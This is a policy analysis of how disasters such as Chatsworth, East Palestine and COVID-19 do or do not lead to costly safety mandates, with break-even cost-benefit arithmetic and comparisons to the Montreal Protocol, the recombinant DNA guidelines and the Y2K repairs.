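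The strongest safety argument for the mandate is probably the risk of a chlorine release. The FRA based its estimate on past accidents, none of which had released a toxic gas in the middle of a large city. Suppose such a release killed 2,259 people, the official count of immediate deaths at Bhopal. At $6 million per death, the loss would be $13.6 billion, and PTC would break even if it prevented one such release every 16 years. If the release killed 10,000 people, preventing one every 72 years would be enough. These rates still seem high for a country whose railroads had carried chlorine for decades without an accident nearly that deadly, but they are much less implausible than three collisions like Chatsworth a year.

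### The business benefits

The FRA thought PTC might eventually pay for itself in other ways. More precise information about trains could help dispatchers fit more of them onto a line, and better speed control could save 5 percent of the large railroads' diesel, worth $175 million a year. More reliable deliveries might persuade shippers to move freight from trucks to trains, which are safer. The resulting drop in truck accidents could be worth $744 million a year by 2022. On these assumptions, the rule would break even within 18 years at the lower discount rate and by year 24 at the higher one.

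Railroads objected to this argument. Progressive Railroading (2010) reported that their trade association had commissioned an analysis disputing that the benefits would be substantial. The railroads had a motive to say so, but they also had a good technical reason. They were adding PTC to their existing signals to save money and time, and most of the hoped-for gains required replacing those signals with a system that tracks every train continuously. The GAO agreed that PTC alone was unlikely to produce business benefits and that the FRA was right to leave them out of its main estimate. It had little confidence in the precision of the FRA's figures, some of which rested on information up to ten years old, but it accepted that costs probably exceeded benefits.

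PTC cost more to install than forecast. The Independent puts the cost of development and installation at roughly $15 billion, about three times the $4.8 billion implied by the first table. Inflation and discounting explain only part of the difference. Freight railroads paid for most of their own equipment, while commuter lines depended largely on state and local governments. Federal grants and loans came to about $3.4 billion, according to the Federal Railroad Administration (2020).

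### Missed deadlines and later crashes

The Act gave railroads until December 31, 2015, to install positive train control. The Los Angeles Times' *Full coverage of September 2008 Metrolink crash and aftermath* shows that two of the largest railroads, BNSF and Union Pacific, warned within a month of the collision that the system's complexity might delay a complete rollout. By 2013 many components were still in development. Some railroads took each locomotive out of service twice, once to begin installing the hardware and again when the software was ready. Commuter lines struggled to obtain radio frequencies in big cities. The FRA had ten specialists and one supervisor to review the safety plans of 37 railroads, and it expected each plan to run to hundreds of pages.

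In October 2015, about two months before the deadline, Congress extended it to the end of 2018 and allowed railroads that had installed their equipment up to two more years. Five months earlier, an Amtrak train had derailed in Philadelphia, killing eight people. PTC prevents this kind of accident, but the derailment was evidently not enough to make Congress keep the deadline once most railroads said they could not meet it.

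By June 2018, PTC was in operation on 66 percent of the required freight miles but only 2 percent of the passenger network. The railroads did not have it running on all 57,536 required miles until December 2020. The law originally covered about 70,000 miles, but the FRA dropped lines that would no longer carry passengers or toxic gases and exempted some other low-risk lines.

The fatal passenger train accidents during the wait included four of the kinds that PTC is designed to prevent:

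- In December 2013 a Metro-North train entered a 30 mph curve in the Bronx at 82 mph and derailed, killing four people.
- In May 2015 the Amtrak train in Philadelphia took a 50 mph curve at 106 mph. The NTSB concluded that PTC would have prevented the derailment.
- In December 2017 an Amtrak train derailed on a curve near DuPont, Washington, killing three.
- In February 2018 an Amtrak train hit a parked freight train in South Carolina, killing two employees.

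The National Association of Railroad Passengers cites all four accidents in its case for positive train control (PTC). Only the last two happened after the original deadline, so at most five of the 17 deaths can be blamed on the extension.

At $9 million a life, the 17 deaths come to $153 million, and injuries might bring the total to about $270 million. That is around $22 million a year over the 12 years between the law and full operation, compared with an annual cost of $880 million. The crashes hardly change the cost-benefit comparison, partly because the FRA had already assumed in its forecast that accidents like these would continue without PTC. But they suggest that cheaper measures deserved more attention. Metro-North's existing signal system kept trains apart but did not enforce the speed limit on the curve, and after the Bronx derailment the FRA ordered the railroad to add speed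 control.

Hurrying to install train control was also dangerous, because an unreliable system that crews learn to switch off could be worse than one installed late. China had not tested its train control system enough before a 2011 collision that killed 40 people. In Spain, 79 people died in 2013 when a train derailed with its control system switched off because it worked badly.

Positive train control (PTC) has probably made the worst accidents rarer since 2020, as *Rail Safety and Opportunities for Progress* argues. But most of the 31 percent fall in the train accident rate since 2005 must have other causes, because analysts expected PTC to prevent less than 2 percent of collisions and derailments. PTC also still depends on drivers in some places. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026) describes seven recent accidents in which crews failed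 to keep to restricted speed, and emphasizes operations in PTC's restricted mode.

### Safety measures that put people on the road

In 1998 the FRA had also warned that if train control made passenger trains too expensive, operators might cut services and passengers would switch to "less safe forms of transportation", which mostly means cars. Amtrak likewise warned in 2009 that the mandate threatened routes in a dozen states. The FRA then created exemptions for some lines with little traffic, which may have prevented much of this harm.

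Americans switched to a more dangerous way of traveling after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with the same months in earlier years. He estimated that about 350 more people died because travelers drove instead of flying, which is more than died aboard the four hijacked planes. Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon, in *Driving Fatalities after 9/11* (2009), controlled for weather and other factors and reached much higher estimates of 327 deaths a month in late 2001 and perhaps 2,300 in all. Jenny Su and colleagues (2009) found that the increase was concentrated in the Northeast, where they thought stress had made people drive worse.

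Fear explains most of that shift, but a safety mandate seems to have added to it. In a separate 2007 study, Blalock and colleagues compared airports that introduced compulsory baggage screening at different times. They found that screening reduced passenger numbers by about 6 percent, and estimated that the resulting switch to driving could have caused more than 100 road deaths. A cost-benefit analysis of the screening rule should count those deaths as well as spending on equipment and staff.

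Britain's railways had a similar problem after October 17, 2000, when a cracked rail broke under an express train at Hatfield, north of London, killing four people. Railtrack, the company that owned the tracks, did not know how many other rails were about to break. It imposed more than a thousand emergency speed restrictions, which disrupted the network for months and pushed some passengers into cars. Five additional road deaths would have exceeded the number killed in the derailment, but so small an increase would be almost impossible to detect among about 3,400 road deaths a year. As with the first evacuation at Fukushima, slowing the trains was easier to defend in the first days, before engineers had inspected the track, than months later.

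## Disasters without mandates, and mandates without disasters

Each of the seven disasters described so far led to costly new rules or restrictions, which is partly why people remember them. The list leaves out costly mandates that governments adopted without a disaster, and disasters after which little changed, so it cannot show that a disaster is necessary or sufficient for such mandates.

Studying only the disasters that led to costly mandates cannot show whether disasters make mandates more likely. Suppose a hypothetical country has 20 industrial disasters in a century, and seven of them (35 percent) lead to costly mandates. The century also contains 400 comparable periods in which an industry's safety is under discussion but no disaster happens. If 14 of those periods produce a mandate, the rate is 3.5 percent, so a disaster makes a mandate ten times as likely. If 140 of them do, the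 rate is 35 percent, and disasters make no difference. Even in the first scenario, 14 of the 21 mandates come without a disaster, so disasters can make mandates much more likely without being necessary for them.

A real count would be hard to make, because quiet periods leave few records. The table gives examples of each combination instead.

| | Costly mandate or restriction | Little or nothing |
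|---|---|---|
| **Disaster** | The seven cases so far | East Palestine derailment; COVID-19 and pandemic preparedness |
| **No disaster** | Montreal Protocol; recombinant DNA guidelines; year 2000 repairs; rear-view cameras | Most industries in most years |

The nuclear rules that multiplied in the 1970s, before Three Mile Island, also belong in the bottom left. Some entries are not strictly safety mandates. Pandemic preparedness is mostly public spending, and most firms fixed their computers for the year 2000 though no law required it.

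### The East Palestine derailment

On February 3, 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. According to NTSB's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* (2024), 38 cars left the track, including 11 tank cars carrying hazardous materials, and a fire broke out. Three days later, the official in charge had the vinyl chloride in five tank cars released and burned, which sent a mushroom cloud over the town. The investigators concluded that the burn was unnecessary and that the railroad and its contractors had given the official incomplete and misleading information. Nobody died or was injured.

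The accident drew national attention, and within weeks Ohio's two senators, Democrat Sherrod Brown and Republican J.D. Vance, introduced the Railway Safety Act. The bill called for more trackside detectors, stricter rules for hazardous cargo, two-person crews and much larger fines. It passed the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2023 by 16 votes to 11, according to APTA's *S. 576, the “Railway Safety Act of 2023”* (2024). NOTUS's *Why the Rail Safety Push Stalled Out in Congress* (2024) describes rail safety as a rare issue on which Joe Biden and Donald Trump agreed.

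The bill met two of Kingdon's three conditions for a policy window but lacked the third, political support. It needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. The Washington Examiner's *Senate taps brakes on rail safety bill ahead of Sherrod Brown election* reports that all 51 members of the Democratic caucus supported it, so it needed nine Republican votes. The Hill's *McConnell stands in way of Brown, Vance victory on Rail Safety Act* (2024) reports that seven Republicans had backed it publicly but that their leader, Mitch McConnell, opposed it. Railroads had spent $69 million on lobbying in three years. Brown was also running for reelection, and Republicans had little reason to give him a legislative victory.

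Brown lost his seat that November to Bernie Moreno, who co-sponsored a new version of the bill in 2026. The White House supported it too, so electoral rivalry cannot fully explain the delay. A House committee put the rail provisions into a larger transport bill in May 2026, according to *Three Years After East Palestine Train Derailment* (2026), from Congressman Deluzio's office. But the full House never debated it, as Davis notes in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (2026).

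In July the transportation secretary asked senators to attach the Railway Safety Act to a transport bill that Congress had to pass. *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language* (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026) reports that the Republican chair of a key committee was leaning against using a short-term extension to carry the bill. After the Democrats won the Senate in November, Maria Cantwell, who will lead the Commerce Committee again, said the bill was "absolutely" a priority (Datoc and Sivak, 2026, *Rail safety legislation within reach for Senate Democrats*). If it passes in 2027, the change of party control will probably be a bigger reason than the derailment.

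The bill's cost does not explain much of this. The Congressional Budget Office's *S. 576, Railway Safety Act of 2023* (2024) estimates that the bill would cost private firms less than $198 million a year, under a quarter of the yearly cost of positive train control. The railroads would pay most of it. Suppose the true figure is $100 million, the bill halves the risk of such accidents, and each accident costs $500 million, roughly what Norfolk Southern agreed to pay in a settlement. The break-even probability is then $100 million / (0.5 × $500 million), or 40 percent a year. That makes the bill poor value unless it would also prevent a much worse accident in a city, but Congress had mandated train control despite a far worse ratio of costs to benefits.

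A better objection is that the bill only partly addressed what went wrong in the accident. The 2026 version requires detectors an average of every 15 miles, which its sponsor Jon Husted says "would have made all the difference in the world". But the last three detectors the train passed were already about 15 miles apart on average, with gaps of about 11 and 19 miles. The second found the bearing 103°F hotter than the air, well below the 170°F difference at which the railroad told crews to stop. By the time the third measured a difference of 253°F, it was too late to prevent the derailment. A lower threshold might have prevented it without any new equipment, though it would also have stopped more trains unnecessarily.

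A rule requiring two-person crews would not have helped. The train had three crew members, and Spence (2026) notes in *Congress makes big push to improve rail safety* that investigators did not fault them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Congress should vote no on the Railway Safety Act, says coalition* calls the crew rule the top item on the unions' wish list. It also warns that higher rail costs would push hazardous cargo onto the roads, where it is more dangerous.

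Regulators did act on their own. In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration required two-person crews on most trains, and another agency required railroads to give emergency services electronic records of hazardous cargo. But the Federal Railroad Administration had proposed the crew rule before the derailment, and Congress had ordered the cargo rule in 2015. Railroads also announced plans to install hundreds of detectors voluntarily, which left less for a new law to add.

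### COVID-19 and the next pandemic

COVID-19 was a far larger disaster. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, the official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths run from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for the next pandemic (Buntz, 2021, *White House envisions $65 billion plan to battle future pandemics*).

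Congress considered much smaller sums. The administration asked for $15 billion as a first installment, according to an opinion article in The Hill. A House committee approved $16 billion, while senators discussed at most $8 billion. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found only $2.7 billion left in the bill, which never passed. In December 2022 Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, which costs much less than the vaccines and factories in the original plan.

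By the report's usual arithmetic, the plan was a much better buy than the rail bill. Spread over ten years, it would have cost $6.5 billion a year. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, a loss of about $9 trillion at $9 million per life. If the plan reduced the harm from a similar pandemic by only a tenth, it would break even if the annual chance of one were $6.5 billion / (0.1 × $9 trillion), or 0.72 percent. That is about one every 140 years, and the world had two in about a century, in 1918 and 2020. The $9 million figure may be too high for a disease that mostly killed old people. At a third of that value, the plan would break even with one such pandemic every 46 years, so its merits would depend on reducing the harm by more than a tenth.

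Taxpayers would have paid for the plan, so no regulated industry had a reason to fight it as the railroads fought the rail bill. It still lacked political support, because it had to compete for money with everything else in a large spending bill and because the public health agencies that would carry it out had become unpopular with many Republicans. Healio's *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic* (2024) reports that the main preparedness law lapsed in September 2023. Less than two months earlier, 19 congressional Republicans who saw the pandemic as evidence against the agencies had demanded, among other things, that the law's funding return to its level before COVID-19.

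The government estimated that it needed $79.5 billion for vaccines, drugs and similar defenses from 2023 to 2027. Center Forward (2024) reports a projected shortfall of $46.4 billion, or nearly 60 percent. Most of these defenses had no cheap substitute. Congress could wait and fund an emergency response after the next outbreak, which costs nothing until then but gives up the months in which preparation would help most.

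### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have sometimes restricted a profitable product before anyone had identified a victim. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, although nobody had measured any ozone loss. Other propellants were already available and cheaper, so the ban cost consumers very little.

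Replacing CFCs in refrigerators was harder, and industry resisted wider limits. In May 1985, three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987, requiring industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cut into a phaseout. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, reports that the world has eliminated 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

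The "ozone hole" made the danger easy to picture, but its part in the treaty is disputed. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later played down its influence because scientists had not yet established in 1987 that CFCs caused it. Governments had also adopted a framework treaty on ozone in March 1985, two months before the British measurements appeared. The measurements may therefore have accelerated a process already under way, as disasters do in the weak form of the claim.

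CFC producers and the makers of refrigerators and air conditioners had to pay first. The Option Space argues that DuPont, the largest producer, changed sides because it had developed profitable alternatives, but when DuPont endorsed international limits in 1986, it still expected to need about five years to bring some of them to market. It could hope, though, to sell expensive replacements under rules that also bound its competitors. The treaty was also cheap relative to the harm it would prevent. The EPA estimated in 1988 that it would cost the United States $21 billion through 2075 and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly from fewer skin cancer deaths.

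### The recombinant DNA guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to hold off on the most worrying kinds of experiment. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and worked out the conditions for resuming. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders in June 1976.

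The guidelines required stricter precautions for experiments suspected of being more dangerous. They graded laboratories from P1, an ordinary bench where scientists worked carefully, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks. For riskier experiments, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria, of which no more than one in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines prohibited a few experiments, including any that would put genes for potent toxins into bacteria.

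Scientists bore most of the burden, because they faced delays and needed access to special laboratories. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene needed a P4 facility and had to take its work to a British germ warfare laboratory. Genentech, a young company, avoided the problem by building the gene from chemicals, which needed much less containment, and produced human insulin first. The weakened bacteria were a reasonably cheap substitute for a sealed building, and in many cases let research continue with modest precautions.

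The restrictions were unusually easy to impose because the people who would have to obey them had proposed them, and a single agency could enforce them by withdrawing grants. Congress considered several bills in 1977 that would have extended the rules to private companies, but none passed. The case therefore shows that scientists will sometimes accept costly limits without a disaster, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a legislature would impose them on an unwilling industry.

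No known illness resulted from the experiments, and the NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially from 1978 onward. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the whole episode was unnecessary. The precautions still look sensible by the definition of overreaction used for Fukushima, because in 1974 nobody knew how altered bacteria would behave, the delay was short for most experiments, and the NIH loosened the rules as evidence came in.

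### Year 2000 repairs

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year. In 2000, such a program might calculate the age of someone born in 1960 as 00 − 60 = −60. Programmers could fix this by rewriting every date with four digits. A cheaper method, called windowing, treated low numbers as years in the 2000s and high numbers as years in the 1900s, but it only postponed the problem for a few decades.

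The US Commerce Department estimated in 1999 that the country would spend about $100 billion on the Year 2000 computer problem between 1995 and 2001, including more than $8 billion by the federal government. The consulting firm Gartner had estimated the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. These totals probably overstate the cost of repairs alone, because many firms also replaced old computers that they would soon have replaced anyway.

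Most of the spending on Year 2000 computer repairs needed no mandate. American bank regulators set deadlines, and Congress passed laws to encourage firms to share information and to limit lawsuits, but a firm with a faulty payroll system had its own reasons to fix it, since it would get most of the benefit. That is much less true of a railroad installing detectors, because part of the harm from a derailment falls on the town beside the track.

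Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and people have argued ever since about why. The Australian economist John Quiggin thinks much of the money spent preparing for the Y2K bug was wasted. Countries that started late and spent little, such as Italy and Russia, had few serious failures, as did many small businesses that had done nothing. He argues that organizations should have repaired critical systems in advance and fixed the rest only if they failed.

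Defenders of the effort reply that the late starters relied less on computers and could use corrected software that others had paid for. Some faults did get through, including a date error in a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, that gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results in Down syndrome screening and went unnoticed until May 2000. Quiggin's comparison is good evidence against repairing everything, but it does not show that banks and power companies could safely have waited. The disputed number in the break-even formula was *L*. Unrepaired programs were almost certain to misread the date, on a day everyone knew in advance, and that fixed deadline may have focused attention as well as a disaster would have.

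### Testing the Option Space's conditions

The Option Space looked for conditions that make a crisis likely to produce an international agreement, in order to judge what a warning shot from AI might achieve. It found five:

- an institution that can bring countries together and draft a treaty;
- clear evidence of what caused the harm;
- harm that crosses borders;
- political interests that favor cooperation;
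- a solution ready to use.

Chernobyl met all of these conditions. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and radioactive fallout reached Scandinavia within days. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the necessary experts and lawyers, and the Soviet Union was a member. Within five months, countries agreed on two treaties, one on early warning of accidents and one on assistance. Three Mile Island had led to no treaty because the harm stayed within the United States. But American utilities created an inspectorate, INPO, after that accident, and it became the model for a world association of nuclear operators after Chernobyl.

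The next table applies the conditions to the five cases above. Only the ozone and COVID-19 cases are direct tests, because nobody was seeking a treaty in the other three.

| Case | Institution | Known cause | Cross-border harm | Aligned interests | Ready solution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes | Not yet proven | Yes | Yes | Partly | Strong treaty |
| COVID-19 | Weak | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Weak treaty, little US money |
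| East Palestine | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No law so far |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | No harm yet | Possible | Mostly | Yes | US guidelines |
| Year 2000 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Repairs, mostly voluntary |

Clear attribution does not seem essential, since the ozone treaty came before scientists had settled the cause of the hole. The rail bill shows that a ready solution is not enough. Cross-border harm did not guarantee a strong agreement on pandemics. World Health Organization members adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025 after more than three years of talks, but it has no direct enforcement and the United States did not join. The Option Space attributes this to geopolitical rivalry and the dispute over where the virus came from.

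Aligned interests fit the results best, but they are much easier to see once one knows who voted for what than in advance. A fair test needs evidence from before the outcome. DuPont's change of position in 1986 qualifies, and so does McConnell's opposition to the rail bill, which both parties knew about before the bill failed.

Five conditions are also a lot to draw from the study's four main cases, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, ozone and COVID-19. The author chose them partly because they often come up in debates about AI, which brings back the selection problem. Chatham House studied the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19, and also concluded that existing institutions and aligned incentives matter. It also asked who has the authority to act without waiting for everyone's consent. The NIH had that authority over its grant holders in 1976, whereas supporters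 of the rail bill needed support from nine Republican senators.

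## What the seven cases share and where they differ

All seven disasters led to costly rules or restrictions, so comparing them can show how such rules come about, though not how often. The first table lists the disasters and the main rules that followed.

| Disaster and place | Deaths | Main rule and time after the disaster | Drafted beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, United States | 105 | New-drug clause, 8 months | Bill yes, clause no |
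| Thalidomide, West Germany and elsewhere | Uncertain; roughly 10,000 children had severe birth defects | Proof of efficacy and control of drug trials, 11 months | Yes |
| Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania | None detected | NRC action plan, about 1 year | Partly |
| Bhopal, India | 2,259 by the official immediate count; some estimates exceed 20,000 | US disclosure law, 1 year 10 months; OSHA standard, 7 years 2 months | Very little |
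| Deepwater Horizon, Gulf of Mexico | 11 | Drilling safety rule, 6 months | Partly |
| Fukushima, Japan | 1 officially from radiation; over 2,300 indirect in the prefecture | German closure law, under 5 months; US order on spare equipment, 1 year; Japan's new standards, 2 years 4 months | In Germany, yes |
| Chatsworth, Los Angeles | 25 | Train control law, 5 weeks | Yes |

The second table covers the rules themselves.

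| Case | Fit with the cause | Estimated cost | Who paid | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | Close | No good estimate | Drug makers | The duty to apply before sale, now with approval |
| Thalidomide | Poor for efficacy, fair for trials | Roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug | Drug makers and patients | Proof of efficacy, with faster routes to approval |
| Three Mile Island | Mostly close | No reliable total | Utilities' customers and shareholders | Training and inspections; wider rules under review since 2025 |
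| Bhopal | Fairly close | OSHA standard: $889 million a year, later $406 million | Chemical firms and their customers | The basic duties; later additions face reversal |
| Deepwater Horizon | Close | $183 million a year, later revised to $131 million | Oil companies | The 2010 rule; parts of the 2016 rule are looser |
| Fukushima | Poor in Germany, close in the US except for floods | Germany: €3–8 billion a year; US: about $4 billion in all | Electricity customers, utilities and people breathing coal smoke | Germany's closures; the American equipment |
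| Chatsworth | Almost exact | $13.2 billion over 20 years | Freight railroads and taxpayers | The mandate, apart from exempted lines |

*Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) takes a similar approach. It compares ten cases from offshore oil, nuclear power and finance, and examines how rules change after a crisis rather than whether they do. The concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (2017), acknowledges that some rules need no crisis and gives the Acid Rain Program in the 1990 Clean Air Act as an example. The same law required the chemical accident rules that followed Bhopal, so a single statute can contain both kinds of rule.

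### Why the death toll explains so little

*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) lists severity, clear villains and victims, and a pattern of repeated crises among the things that separate significant reform from cosmetic reform. In these seven cases, repetition seems to have mattered more than severity. Three Mile Island led to very expensive rules although it killed nobody, and the rules that followed Bhopal, the deadliest of the seven, were the slowest to arrive. The release at Institute made Bhopal look like an American problem, and Chatsworth came less than four years after the chlorine release at Graniteville.

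Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He measured each event's deaths, property damage and the number of people it could affect, then looked for changes in the policy agenda over the next two years. He concluded that different types of disaster produce different politics. The Exxon Valdez spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress, while Three Mile Island, whose effects were less tangible, had less concrete results in an already polarized debate. That account of Three Mile Island may be true of Congress, but it badly understates what the NRC did.

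Birkland has since called his early theory "rather mechanistic". He had measured how much people discussed a problem after a disaster but not what they said about it. He now thinks that large events become symbols and that each side gives them the meaning that suits its goals. The thalidomide case fits this revised view well because Kefauver used a safety disaster to pass a rule about efficacy.

### Rules written before and after the disaster

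Lawmakers can act faster when a proposal is already prepared. Congress could pass the train control law within five weeks of the crash because both houses had already approved versions of it. In *Reform in Real Time*, the public policy scholar Christopher Carrigan traces the offshore safety management rule back to work that the regulator and the American Petroleum Institute began in the early 1990s. The regulator started preparing a rule in 2006, but it took the spill to make the program mandatory.

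Proposals prepared before a disaster often fit its cause less well, though. Kefauver's efficacy requirement and Germany's nuclear exit predated the disasters that revived them, and neither had much to do with what had gone wrong. Officials wrote most of the closer-fitting measures afterwards, including the new-drug clause, the operator training rules and the 2010 well tests. FDA's *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* lists several changes the agency had wanted since Roosevelt's election, such as food standards, factory inspections and a ban on false therapeutic claims, but proof of safety before sale is not among them.

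It makes sense that rules written after an accident fit its cause better than rules written earlier, because their writers know which part failed. Someone writing a rule five years before the accident was addressing whatever problem seemed important then. Train control is an exception because investigators had already recommended it for the same kind of crash. That rule fits the cause almost perfectly but still costs about twenty times what it saves.

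Coglianese and Carrigan (2012), in *Oversight in Hindsight*, worry more about haste. The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster* (2013) summarizes their argument that lawmakers act on incomplete facts after a disaster, that many use the disaster to promote pet projects, and that the resulting reforms can lead to future calamities. Several of the seven cases involved old projects, but the hasty measures were different ones. The efficacy rule, an old project, followed years of hearings, whereas a senator introduced the new-drug clause within weeks of the elixir deaths. That clause fitted the cause closely and has lasted. Seven cases are too few to establish a general pattern, but they are a reason to treat haste and opportunism as separate problems.

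### Someone ready to use the event

In several cases an official or legislator connected the disaster to a proposal. The FDA's Walter Campbell did this in 1937, Kefauver's staff did it by leaking the story of Frances Kelsey, and Henry Waxman helped by releasing Union Carbide's memo.

Carrigan's figures show how little time such people have. In March 2010, the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* published 20 articles mentioning offshore oil or gas. In May they published more than 200, but by August coverage was approaching its usual level. In the 14 years before the spill, only one congressional hearing involving the offshore regulator had seriously considered regulation. There were 13 such hearings in 2010 and three in 2012.

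BOEMRE used its existing powers to publish its drilling rule in October 2010, after most of the news coverage had ended, but the bill to abolish the cap on oil companies' liability failed in the Senate. An agency with existing powers may need public attention only to start making a rule, whereas a bill needs support until the final vote.

### From the law to working equipment

Balleisen thinks crisis-driven change often takes a decade or more, because it is hard to work out what happened and then to write and carry out a policy. Most of the main rules in the first table came within about a year, but putting safety changes into practice often took longer. Railroads did not have train control running on every required line until 12 years after Chatsworth. The last duties in the EPA's chemical accident rule took effect more than 14 years after Bhopal, and most of the fall in risk at American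 reactors came after 1985. A decade is a reasonable estimate for rules that require firms to install complicated equipment or change how they manage a plant. The new-drug clause could work sooner because a firm mainly had to test its product and file an application.

Acting quickly can also make a rule legally weak. In June 2010 the offshore regulator imposed new tests and inspections by sending companies a notice. That October, a court ruled that the notice had no legal force because the agency had skipped public comment. By then the drilling safety rule included many of the same requirements.

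### Disasters abroad

A foreign disaster can be enough to trigger costly safety measures. Thalidomide injured few Americans, the Bhopal leak happened in India, and Fukushima is thousands of miles from Germany, but the United States acted after the first two and Germany after the third. Balleisen explains this by "proximity", meaning how much people think a crisis has implications for them. Similar technology or institutions can create proximity at any distance. Merkel relied on this kind of similarity when she compared Japan's technology with Germany's. After Bhopal, Americans had Union Carbide's plant in West Virginia to worry about, and in 1962 they had thalidomide trials in their own country.

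Birkland also thinks communications matter. Television could send pictures of the Exxon Valdez spill from Alaska to the rest of the country in real time, and he doubts that the same spill would have had as much influence 20 years earlier. But news from abroad is not always enough, as the slow American reaction to thalidomide shows.

Birkland also notes that countries drew different conclusions from Fukushima. Germany closed reactors, while American regulators ordered spare equipment. A foreign disaster may leave politicians more freedom to choose a remedy, because no accident has shown what is wrong at home.

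### Who finally pays

Regulated firms often pass the cost on. Japanese households paid for idle reactors through higher electricity prices, and taxpayers helped pay for train control on commuter lines. American utilities recovered much of their nuclear spending from customers, but state commissions made shareholders absorb some of it.

How much of a safety rule's cost a firm can pass on to customers depends largely on whether its competitors are covered too. If a rule covers every seller in a market, they can all raise their prices. The 2010 drilling rule added about 1.5 percent to the cost of a typical deepwater well, but Gulf producers sell at a world price, and many of their rivals drill elsewhere. The Gulf producers probably absorbed most of the cost or offered the government less for new leases. If they offered less, the government lost revenue.

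Train control costs about $880 million a year, or roughly $3 per American, which few people would notice. That averages about $24 million for each of the 37 railroads that had to submit safety plans, so the railroads had a much stronger reason to complain.

Some of the safety measures damaged people's health or led to deaths, and a firm's accounts would not show these harms. Patients died waiting for drugs, frail evacuees died after leaving Fukushima's nursing homes, and Germans breathed more coal smoke.

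### Stopping an activity or changing it

Most of the rules changed how firms worked. Germany instead ended nuclear power, Japan stopped nearly all its reactors for years, and the United States halted deepwater drilling for months. The drug laws fall in between, because they keep each new product off the market until the firm has supplied evidence.

Coglianese and Carrigan point out that only a ban can eliminate a risk. But people still want the electricity or the oil, and the substitute may be dangerous too. Changing a practice leaves some of the risk but can be far cheaper. The American nuclear industry estimated its total spending after Fukushima at about $4 billion, close to the lower estimate of what Germany's closures cost in a single year.

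A temporary halt also gives regulators leverage. Interior lifted the drilling moratorium in October 2010 on condition that firms met its new requirements, but it did not approve the first deepwater permit until the end of February 2011. In practice, the halt lasted about nine months, twice as long as the formal moratorium. Meanwhile, oil companies formed joint ventures to build equipment for containing a spill. Noble Energy won that first permit partly because it could use one group's capping system.

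The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Breakdown in the United States* summarizes Romano's proposal to add sunset clauses to laws passed in a crisis, so that they expire unless legislators renew them. This would suit a rule with high running costs, such as train control, where maintenance makes up nearly two-thirds of the estimated cost. The length of the clause would matter, though, because a five-year limit would have ended the train control mandate in 2013, before most of the system was working. A sunset clause would do little about Germany's closures, which become harder to reverse as dismantling continues.

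### Blaming the regulator

An accident does not prove that the rules were bad. If good rules keep the chance of a major blowout at 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is still about 40 percent. Yet critics and lawmakers typically blame regulation first after a disaster, according to Coglianese and Carrigan.

The breakup of the Minerals Management Service best illustrates their concern. The Interior Department announced it a month after the explosion, while oil was still flowing, because the agency both regulated oil companies and collected revenue from them. In the later *Captured by Disaster?* (2014), Carrigan complains that most observers asked why the industry had captured the agency, while few seriously considered how far it had done so or how much this had contributed to the spill. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports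 his view that the worst misconduct was largely in the revenue unit, separate from the safety regulators. He puts more weight on pressure from Congress, presidents and the public to produce more energy.

Carrigan found that breaking up the old regulator did little to change how its staff worked together. He sees some value in such symbolic reform because it can satisfy the demand for action without committing the government to a policy the public may soon stop wanting. If he is right, merging the safety and leasing bureaus again in 2026 should do little harm, although people who investigated the old regulator disagree. In a presentation, Balleisen raises the possibility that the whole response to the spill was limited or cosmetic. That description fits the reorganization much better than it fits the drilling rules, which changed how crews test and seal wells.

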